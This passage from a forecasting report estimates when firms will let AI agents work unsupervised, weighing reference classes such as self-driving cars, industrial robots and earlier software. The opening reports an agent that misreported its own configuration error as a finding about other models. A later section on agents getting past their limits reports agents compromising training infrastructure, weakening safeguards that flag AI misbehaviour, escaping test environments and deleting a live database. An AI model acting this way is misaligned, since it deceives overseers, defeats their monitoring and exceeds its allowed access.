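While running a pilot experiment on other models, GPT-6 Astra set too low a limit on how much text they could write, so 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A manager who read only the conclusion would have been misled, and the result would have looked complete.

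Epoch repeated the trial in November with six newer models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on its index of benchmark scores. None of the six met the employee standard on any task, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, an account of the second trial by Hong (2026).

The trial understates how much work Epoch can delegate to agents, because Epoch removes tasks that agents have mastered. It removed a basic chart-making task once Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. "No model passed any task" therefore refers only to the tasks still in the trial. A commenter on Hong, Burnham and Bye's post saw the same weakness at open-ended work in the first results of the Remote Labor Index, where 45.6% of failures were below professional standard and another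 35.7% were incomplete or malformed.

The coding results are similar. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduces a benchmark that scores whether an agent's code is good enough for a software project's maintainers to accept. Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 45.5%. Cognition found that models struggle to infer what users want, follow unwritten constraints, and foresee the long-term effects of a change, so people have to step in. The company sells a coding agent, Devin, so it has no obvious reason to play down what agents can do.

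Four models that scored 47 to 50% on an earlier version of the benchmark, close behind Opus 5.5's 54.6%, scored only 24 to 29% on the new version, which requires larger changes to larger programs and applies stricter criteria. A firm that chose a supplier using the older scores would have thought the models nearly interchangeable, then found clear differences between them on its hardest work.

### Heavy use in a few places

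OpenAI's researchers now run more agents than they could continuously watch. OpenAI calculated that by mid-August its research organisation was getting 3.1 workdays of agent running time for every workday of human labour, up from less than one before June. Even if the researchers had done nothing but watch, they could have given each hour of agent time less than 20 minutes of attention on average.

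Spending on agents has also risen. At the prices OpenAI charges customers, the median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day in mid-August and $2,400 in October. At the 90th percentile, daily use rose from more than $7,000 to $23,000. Some of the increase may come from a switch to more expensive models. Fortune (2026) noted in September that a few users seem comfortable running many agents, while most use them sparingly and hesitantly.

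According to EconoTimes, the median OpenAI researcher in a hypothetical survey would have given up 40% of their team's headcount to keep the best agents. By this rough measure, OpenAI was part of the way to the AI Futures Project's Automated Coder, for which a company would give up all its human software engineers. But people still set research priorities and decide which results to pursue, and very little of the text that agents produce is high-level planning.

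More activity doesn't translate directly into more progress. OpenAI's researchers write code faster and run more experiments, but the company has also acquired a lot more computing power. It expects the tasks that agents do worst to take up a growing share of researchers' time and become the main bottleneck. The arithmetic is the same as in Narayanan and Kapoor's sandwich, even though OpenAI has a strong incentive to avoid such a bottleneck.

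Outside the AI companies, people hand less of their work to AI. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the agent actions that Anthropic sampled, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent. The sample somewhat overstates coding's lead, because it counts actions instead of jobs and a coding session involves many actions. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that near-daily AI use has more than doubled, but Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* cites polling in which people who use AI at work mostly use it for only part of a task.

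Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex already allow unsupervised work. Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* lists their features for running agents in the background, on a schedule or in teams. An agent that coordinates others can take jobs from a queue and involve a person only when something fails. It is quite plausible that some paying customer already uses these features for day-long software tasks and doesn't fully check the results. If so, the answer to the first-sale question is 2026 or earlier. A judge would have to know how carefully the customer read the code to settle the question.

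### Agents that got past their limits

The failures described so far waste time or mislead people. In 2026 agents also escaped the environments their owners meant to confine them to. This is more serious because caps and undo functions work only if the agent stays where they apply.

On 20 July, OpenAI shut down the service in which it trained models after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It then restored the service with more restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In August, OpenAI added further restrictions after early evidence that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities. The computing allocated to Astra-class models in the affected training work fell by 59% in a week, and researchers moved most of the freed capacity to other models.

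In October OpenAI reported that two internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic behaviour by AI. In November California sued the company over at least 80 incidents in which agents had escaped test environments, according to EconoTimes. The agent that deleted PocketOS's live database had also started out in a test copy. Factory robots such as the Unimate, by contrast, did not look for ways around their safety fences.

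These incidents changed how OpenAI controls its agents, but there is little sign that its staff became less willing to use them. Median daily use roughly quadrupled between mid-August and October, after the July shutdown. That looks less like the end of Cruise than like the response to the Flash Crash, when regulators added automatic pauses and trading programs kept running. But OpenAI is unusually committed to using agents, and a hospital or bank that had suffered the same incident might have stopped using them altogether. A court order in California could also still impose stricter limits.

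### Which precedent the pattern resembles

The evidence from 2026 fits parts of every reference class:

| Reference class | What fits | What doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Self-driving cars | People intervened in most of OpenAI's successful long tasks | Use is growing fast while people still supervise |
| Industrial robots | Use is concentrated in software, where tests and test copies suit agents | Agents sometimes get past their fences |
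| Earlier software automation | Few actions are irreversible, and agents pass many questions to people | Some mistakes look like finished work |
| General-purpose technologies | Most workers use AI for only part of a task | OpenAI's researchers changed how they work within a year |
| The agents' own trend | Success on real work rose quickly | The best models still fall short of Epoch's staff standard |

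Agents differ most clearly from self-driving cars. Waymo had little to sell until it removed the safety driver, whereas agents are worth paying for even when they succeed far less than 90% of the time, as office software was. Developers therefore earn revenue and can learn from a great deal of real use while agents are still unreliable. Cars remain a reasonable guide to work where a mistake does serious harm, and these figures don't show agents doing such work unsupervised.

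Industrial robots and earlier software are much harder to separate as reference classes, because a forecaster using either would expect agents to spread first in software development. Programmers had already prepared the surroundings, which matters in the comparison with robots, and their mistakes are easy to undo, which matters in the comparison with software. If agents spread quickly to work that is easy to undo but that nobody has prepared, such as sorting a small firm's disorganised files, software is the better guide. The tiny shares outside coding slightly favour robots for now, but they may partly reflect the head start programmers had from building the first agents.

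Self-driving cars and general-purpose technologies both suggest that agents will be heavily supervised in 2026, but for different reasons. Poor reliability held back self-driving cars, while factories switching to electricity had to reorganise their work. OpenAI's staff are keen to delegate and know the agents well, but the agents need help to finish more than half of their two-to-four-hour tasks, so reliability is limiting delegation there. Epoch's experience fits the same explanation, since it began automating its chart-making task once a model could do it. Neither organisation is much like an insurer that runs on 30-year-old software and needs its auditor's consent.

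The agents' own trend has predicted capability well, but it covers only capability. It can't show whether organisations will delay adopting agents once they are reliable, because agents aren't yet reliable on most long tasks. A better test would track one kind of task, such as monitoring training runs, and record both the agents' success rate and the date when people stopped reading every result. If agents reached a 99% success rate and researchers were still checking every result two years later, the slow adoption of electricity would seem a much better guide than it does now.

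## Combining the reference classes into one forecast

None of the reference classes fits agents well enough to use alone, and a forecaster who simply picks a favourite has made most of the forecast by taste. A table shows where each class resembles agents and where it doesn't. (Electric motors stand in for general-purpose technologies.)

| | Self-driving cars | Industrial robots | Earlier software | Electric motors | Agents' own record |
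|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | 2010–2014 | About 1959 | 1987 (trading); early 2000s (office robots) | 1882 | 2025 |
| First unsupervised service | 2020 | 1961 | 1987; mid-2000s | At once | Possibly 2026 or earlier |
| Wide use | Not yet | About 12 years after an industry's first US user | About 2009; about 2018 | Early 1920s | Not yet |
| Median forecast error | Too early: executives missed all 18 dates that have passed | 2.9 times too high | 20% too low | Too few forecasts | 30% too low |
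| Mistakes usually cost money, not injury | No | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Yes, in offices |
| Mistakes are usually reversible | No | No | Yes | Unclear | Yes, in offices |
| Works without new hardware | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Needs an outsider's permission | Yes | No | Rarely | No | Depends on the task |
| Partial autonomy is worth paying for | Rarely | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only the direction of the forecast errors can be compared, because the errors are measured in different units, such as the number of US robots in 1990, spending on office robots, and the share of work hours in 2025 in which AI was used. Forecasters expected cars and robots too soon, but underestimated spending on office software and the use of AI at work. Herbert Simon's forecast that machines could replace managers by 1985 is a large exception.

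### Weighting whole classes

One way to combine the classes is to get a probability from each and average them, giving more weight to classes that are more similar to the case at hand. For example, the question might be whether a firm that starts preparing now and uses the best agent on sale will, by the end of 2030, let the agent pay its invoices while fully checking at most one payment in fifty.

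Paying invoices risks money rather than injury, and staff can often recover a wrong payment if they notice it in time. Automating it takes no new hardware but requires consent from a bank and an auditor, and partial automation is worthwhile. If each class gets one point for each feature it shares with paying invoices, earlier software gets four points, robots get two, and cars and motors get one each. The agents' own record shares all five features but covers only capability, so we assume it gets two points instead of five. The probabilities are also assumptions, based loosely on the dates each class implies.

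| Class | Weight | Chance by the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Self-driving cars | 10% | 30% |
| Industrial robots | 20% | 60% |
| Earlier software | 40% | 80% |
| Electric motors | 10% | 5% |
| Agents' own record | 20% | 50% |

The weighted average is 58%. Many forecasters prefer the geometric mean of odds, which multiplies the odds instead of adding the probabilities:

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \prod_i \left(\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}\right)^{w_i}$$

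Here $p_i$ is the probability from class $i$, and the weights $w_i$ add up to 1. This gives 56%, so the choice of method hardly matters here, but it does when one probability is extreme. If the 5% from the motors class became 0.1%, the ordinary average would stay at 57%, but the geometric mean would fall to 47%. This sensitivity improves the forecast if the 0.1% reflects real knowledge, but harms it if somebody made the number up.

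The geometric mean of odds was slightly more accurate than the ordinary average on about 850 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Giving more weight to recent forecasts improved accuracy more than switching between the two averages did. But each of those forecasts came from someone who had considered the whole question, whereas a reference class covers only part of it.

*Average probabilities, not log odds* describes someone who hears 1% from one expert and 10% from another and doesn't know which to trust. The ordinary average is 5.5%, and the geometric mean of odds gives 3.2%. If only one expert is right, and each is equally likely to be, 5.5% is the correct answer. A forecaster who thinks agents will turn out like cars or like software, but doesn't know which, is in a similar position, so the ordinary average seems the better default for reference classes.

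### Classes that repeat each other

Neither kind of average corrects for overlap between the classes. Computers appear among the general-purpose technologies and underlie all the software precedents, and their growth rate also helped set the date of wide use in the robot class. Splitting earlier software into trading, automated release and office robots, and giving each four points, would raise the geometric mean for invoices from 56% to 68% without any new evidence.

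Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is worth only as much as a smaller number of independent ones. If $n$ equally precise sources have errors with correlation $\rho$, they are worth:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

With a correlation of 0.5, five classes provide about as much information as 1.7 independent ones, and adding more classes can't raise that number above two. So a forecaster shouldn't become much more confident because several classes agree.

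Freitas-Groff worked through these problems in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* to estimate the risk that superhuman AI causes human extinction. The reference classes included what happened to other species when more intelligent ones appeared, known extinction threats such as asteroids, past inventions, and product defects. Freitas-Groff started with equal weights, then gave less weight to estimates that largely repeated each other and more to classes with a strong intuitive case.

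The choice of averaging method affected this forecast more than most of the data did. For a 50-year period, the arithmetic mean across classes was 3.75% and the geometric mean was 0.032%. The latter was much lower because many of the estimates were close to zero. A single estimate of exactly zero would have made the geometric mean zero, so Freitas-Groff replaced zeros with the next-lowest value.

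Critics of such exercises complain of "reference-class tennis", in which two sides keep answering each other with rival classes. Freitas-Groff replies that the exercise at least shows which class someone has to rely on to get a high or low answer. Likewise, anyone who gives a probability above 60% on the invoice question has to rely mainly on the class of earlier software.

### Splitting the wait into stages

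A forecaster can split the time until deployment into stages and estimate each stage from the class most informative about it, which avoids having to judge whole classes. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* did something similar for superhuman coders. It estimated what time horizon and reliability they would need and when agents would reach those levels, then simulated the result. Its ranges were wider once it allowed for factors outside the model.

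Trusting an agent with a task takes four stages:

- **Reach the needed reliability.** The agents' own record is the best guide to how fast this goes in tidy work. Self-driving cars and the long-tail model are better guides where rare failures matter.
- **Demonstrate it.** The rule of three gives the number of clean runs, and the volume of work determines how long they take.
- **Gain permission.** Cars and twin-engine airliners are the precedents where a regulator decides. Office software is the precedent where the firm decides.
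- **Reorganise the work.** Robots and electric motors show how long this can take, and office robots show how short it can be.

These stages can overlap. A firm can start tidying its supplier records today, but it can't demonstrate the reliability of an agent that doesn't exist yet. A simple formula for the wait is:

$$T = \max(N\tau + D + P,\; W)$$

$N$ is the number of extra nines the agent needs, and $\tau$ is the number of years each one takes. $D$, $P$ and $W$ are the years needed for demonstration, permission and reorganisation. In the formula, reorganisation runs alongside everything else, but permission starts only after the demonstration. Some approvals could start sooner, so the formula's dates may be slightly late.

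### Three tasks

Every number in the next table is an assumption. The figure in front is the median, and the brackets hold an 80% range.

| Input | Overnight code maintenance | Paying invoices | Hospital medication orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra nines needed | 0.5 (0.25–1) | 1.2 (0.7–2) | 2 (1.3–3) |
| Years per nine | 1.4 (1–2) | 2 (1–4) | 3.6 (2–6.6) |
| Years to demonstrate | 0.2 (0.1–0.4) | 0.6 (0.3–1.2) | 2 (1–4) |
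| Years to gain permission | 0.2 (0.1–0.4) | 0.7 (0.25–2) | 4 (2–8) |
| Years to reorganise | 0.5 (0.25–1) | 2 (1–4) | 5 (2.5–10) |

For code maintenance, the agent updates libraries and fixes small faults overnight in a program with good automated tests. Suppose 90% of the changes that pass the tests are already sound, and the firm needs about 97% because staff can reverse a bad change in the morning. The agent then needs about half a nine more reliability. About 100 changes without a fault would demonstrate the 97% level, and only the firm's own security team has to agree.

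For invoices, suppose the agent gets 95% right today. With a low cap on payments, 99% might be enough, an improvement of 0.7 nines. With a high cap, the firm might need 99.95%, an improvement of two nines. The middle value of 1.2 nines brings accuracy to 99.7%, which takes about 950 error-free payments to demonstrate. A firm that pays 250 invoices a month would need about four months, and the estimate in the table is longer to allow for a failure or a change of model.

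Surveys disagree about how far firms have reorganised their finance departments for AI. Gartner found that only 4% of finance teams had moved beyond pilots. PYMNTS's *CFOs That Already Love Gen AI Are Most Ready for Agentic Applications* cites a September 2025 report in which nearly 7% of finance chiefs at large US firms had agents in live finance work. BriefGlance's *AI Adoption in Finance Accelerates as Productivity Gaps Widen* says 33% of organisations are scaling up AI in accounts payable, but that figure covers all AI, including tools that only read invoices and leave payment to a person. These figures are a reason to allow a typical firm at least a year or two to reorganise.

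In the medication case, the agent renews, changes and stops orders for hospital patients without a clinician approving each one. Suppose it makes a harmful mistake in one order in 100 and the maximum allowed is one in 10,000. It then needs two more nines of reliability, from 99% to 99.99%, and about 30,000 orders without a harmful mistake to demonstrate it. Hospitals are also hard to simulate, and Epic's sepsis tool performed far worse in real use than in tests. The length of the permission stage is a guess, based loosely on the 11 years that twin-engine airliners took to reach the 180-minute limit.

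Treating the inputs as independent and skewed towards long delays (lognormal, in statistical terms) gives these approximate dates, counted from December 2026:

| | Overnight code maintenance | Paying invoices | Hospital medication orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | Early 2028 | Spring 2031 | Mid-2041 |
| 80% range | Late summer 2027 to early 2029 | Spring 2029 to end of 2034 | Early 2036 to spring 2050 |
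| Median if reorganisation starts last | Autumn 2028 | Mid-2033 | Early 2047 |
| Input that moves the date most | Extra nines needed | Years per nine | Years per nine |
| Change in date across that input's range | 1.1 years | 3.6 years | 9.2 years |

The median waits are longer than the sums of their stages' medians because a stage can overrun by far more than it can finish early. For invoices, the stage medians add up to 3.7 years, but the median wait is 4.4 years. The true ranges should also be wider, because the stages are not independent. One incident could both reveal a new kind of failure and make a regulator or bank more cautious.

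For both invoices and medication, the forecast date depends most on the years per nine. For invoices, the number of nines comes second and permission third. Varying permission across its range moves the invoice date by 1.8 years. A forecaster with limited time should therefore study how fast failures disappear in these kinds of work before studying the history of electricity. The firm has more control over the number of nines, since a lower payment cap reduces how many it needs.

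The stage method gives a 44% chance that the well-prepared firm will pay its invoices this way by the end of 2030, and pooling gives 58%. Both estimates are too imprecise for the 14-percentage-point gap to mean much, but the gap shows how easily two reasonable methods can differ. Both forecasts are for an early adopter. If this way of paying invoices spread at the pace Mansfield found for machine tools and robots, half of large firms would be using it 5 to 12 years later, between about 2036 and 2043.

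### What panels and markets expect

Few published forecasts address when people will trust an agent to work alone. The best-documented ones come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a regular survey of AI experts, the public and superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting world events). Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's survey from 20 April to 11 May 2026, which asked when a model would have an 80% success rate on software tasks that take "8 hours or more of human expert effort". Experts gave a median of 2030, superforecasters 2028 and the public 2037.

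These dates already look late. The groups' median forecasts for the longest 80% horizon at the end of 2026 were between 3 and 3.5 hours, but METR measured 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview before the survey closed. Based on the usual ratio between METR's horizons, the best models may have reached eight hours in November. However, an 80% success rate is well below what the code-maintenance example requires, so the panel's range of 2028 to 2030 is plausible for trusted use.

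The panel expects artificial general intelligence much later. It defines this as a system that is on sale, costs no more than five times as much as human labour, and outperforms the 90th-percentile professional at 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The experts' median forecast was an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree by 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, their median year for it is 2050. Firms could trust agents with many separate tasks long before one system met that standard.

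The panel has also forecast what percentage of US work hours a repeat of the St. Louis Fed's study, or a similar one, will estimate "as assisted by generative AI". *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2027*, a prediction market page on Manifold, quotes the question. Before November 2025, experts expected 4% in 2025, 8% in 2027 and 18% in 2030. The share had already reached 5.7% by August 2025. Reaching 18% five years later would require growth of about 26% a year, roughly half the recent rate. Like other surveys of workers' hours, this one would miss agents that work alone.

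In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of such forecasts, including his own for the panel. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and only company leaders were slightly too optimistic. He suggests reading a leader's "six months" as six to 18 months. Todd's early forecasts were often halfway between the old trend and the faster one since 2024, but the faster trend continued. Most forecasters were right, however, that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment. These results are a good reason to shorten the reliability stage but keep the reorganisation stage the same length.

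A Metaculus question about general AI has drawn far more forecasters than one about agents. "When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?" had about 1,800 forecasters and an estimate of April 2033 when Longterm Wiki copied it in February 2026. Metaculus' *When will it be reported (in mainstream media) that Open AI thinks* (2024) is about when OpenAI will think it has agents that can reliably carry out tasks over several days. It is much closer to this report's subject, but it had only one forecaster, whose median was May 2025.

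Metaculus' *Introducing the Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* reports forecasts that overall US employment will fall about 3% by 2035, and that employment in the occupations most exposed to AI will fall 17.2%. One of its professional forecasters, Patrick Molgaard, expects job losses to lag behind capability. He points out that the number of photographic process workers took five years to halve, from 2010 to 2015, after their task had become effectively obsolete.

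Gartner, which sells advice to technology buyers, has made the most specific predictions about deployment:

- In June 2025, Gartner (2025) predicted that "over 40% of agentic AI projects will be canceled by the end of 2027". It also expected agents to make at least 15% of "day-to-day work decisions" autonomously by 2028, up from none in 2024.
- In August 2025, Gartner (2025) predicted that 40% of enterprise applications would include "task-specific AI agents" by the end of 2026, compared with under 5% at the time.
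- In March 2026, Gartner (2026) predicted that at least 80% of governments would "deploy AI agents to automate routine decision-making" by 2028.
- In May 2026, Gartner (2026) predicted that by 2027, 40% of enterprises would "demote or decommission autonomous AI agents" because of gaps in governance that they discovered only after incidents.

The deadline for the applications forecast is close, but that forecast counts any software that includes an agent, even if nobody uses the agent. The forecast for governments could come true if each government used one agent for one routine decision. Only the forecast that agents will make 15% of decisions measures how much they do alone, and it looks too high unless very small decisions count. If agents made 2% of these decisions in 2027, their share would have to grow more than sevenfold within a year to reach 15%.

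Executives are also optimistic. Kaohoon International's *Gartner Survey Reveals 80% of CEOs Say AI Will Force Operational Capability* (2026) reports that 27% of the 469 chief executives and other senior leaders Gartner surveyed expected their organisations to "operate primarily without human intervention" by the end of 2028. But in the stage forecast, even a well-prepared firm has only about a one-in-five chance of leaving its invoices unchecked by the end of 2029.

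### Observations that should move the forecast

New evidence should raise the weight of the classes that made it more likely. If an observation has probability $L_i$ when agents follow class $i$, the new weight is:

$$w_i' = \frac{w_i L_i}{\sum_j w_j L_j}$$

Suppose agents reach a 99% success rate at some office task in 2027, and a year later most firms that use them still check every result. Under the assumed probabilities below, the weight on electric motors would rise from 10% to 25%.

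| Class | Old weight | Chance of this observation | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving cars | 10% | 40% | 17% |
| Industrial robots | 20% | 30% | 25% |
| Earlier software | 40% | 15% | 25% |
| Electric motors | 10% | 60% | 25% |
| Agents' own record | 20% | 10% | 8% |

If each class's own probability stayed the same, the pooled chance for invoices would fall from 58% to 45%.

Manifold's question about whether a leading AI company will say, between 1 April 2026 and the end of 2027, that it lets an agent autonomously manage $10 million worth of computing offers a test in the opposite direction. Suppose the chance of a yes is 50% if agents follow software or their own trend, 40% if they follow robots, 20% if they follow motors and 10% if they follow cars. A yes would then raise the pooled chance for invoices to 64%. The change is small because an AI company's trust in its own agent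 is weak evidence about what a bank or auditor will accept.

Even if the cancellations Gartner predicts happen, they should hardly change the weights given to the reference classes. Most large firms adopted robotic process automation even though, by EY's estimate, many first attempts failed. Whether the firms that cancel try again is more informative. If most do so within a year, that would be a reason to give more weight to earlier software, while mass abandonment would be a reason to give more weight to cars.

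The Remote Labor Index is more useful for estimating how fast reliability improves than for setting the weights. In Manifold's *What will be the best Remote Labor Index score*, traders' median for the end of 2026 was about 30%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported a best score of 15.8%, for Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic later reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2. The market counts only scores from the benchmark's own publishers, so Anthropic's figure doesn't resolve it. The rise from 16% to 41% also doesn't justify a much shorter time per nine, because the failure rate fell by only 30%.

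A firm's own records are more useful for this. If an agent's failure rate on real invoices falls tenfold in a year, the firm should cut its estimate from two years per nine to about one, which moves the median date from spring 2031 to spring 2030. If the failure rate only halves in a year, each nine takes 3.3 years and the median moves to the second half of 2032. Insurance matters less for this task. If cheaper cover with higher limits halved the time needed for permission, payments would start only about five months sooner.

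The precedent of driverless cars may also change. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel expected their share of US ride-hailing trips to grow from 0.27% in late 2024 to 20% by the end of 2030, according to Wladawsky-Berger (2025). If that happens, driverless cars will have reached a fifth of that market about ten years after their first unsupervised service, and forecasters will have much better evidence of how fast trust spreads after a slow start.
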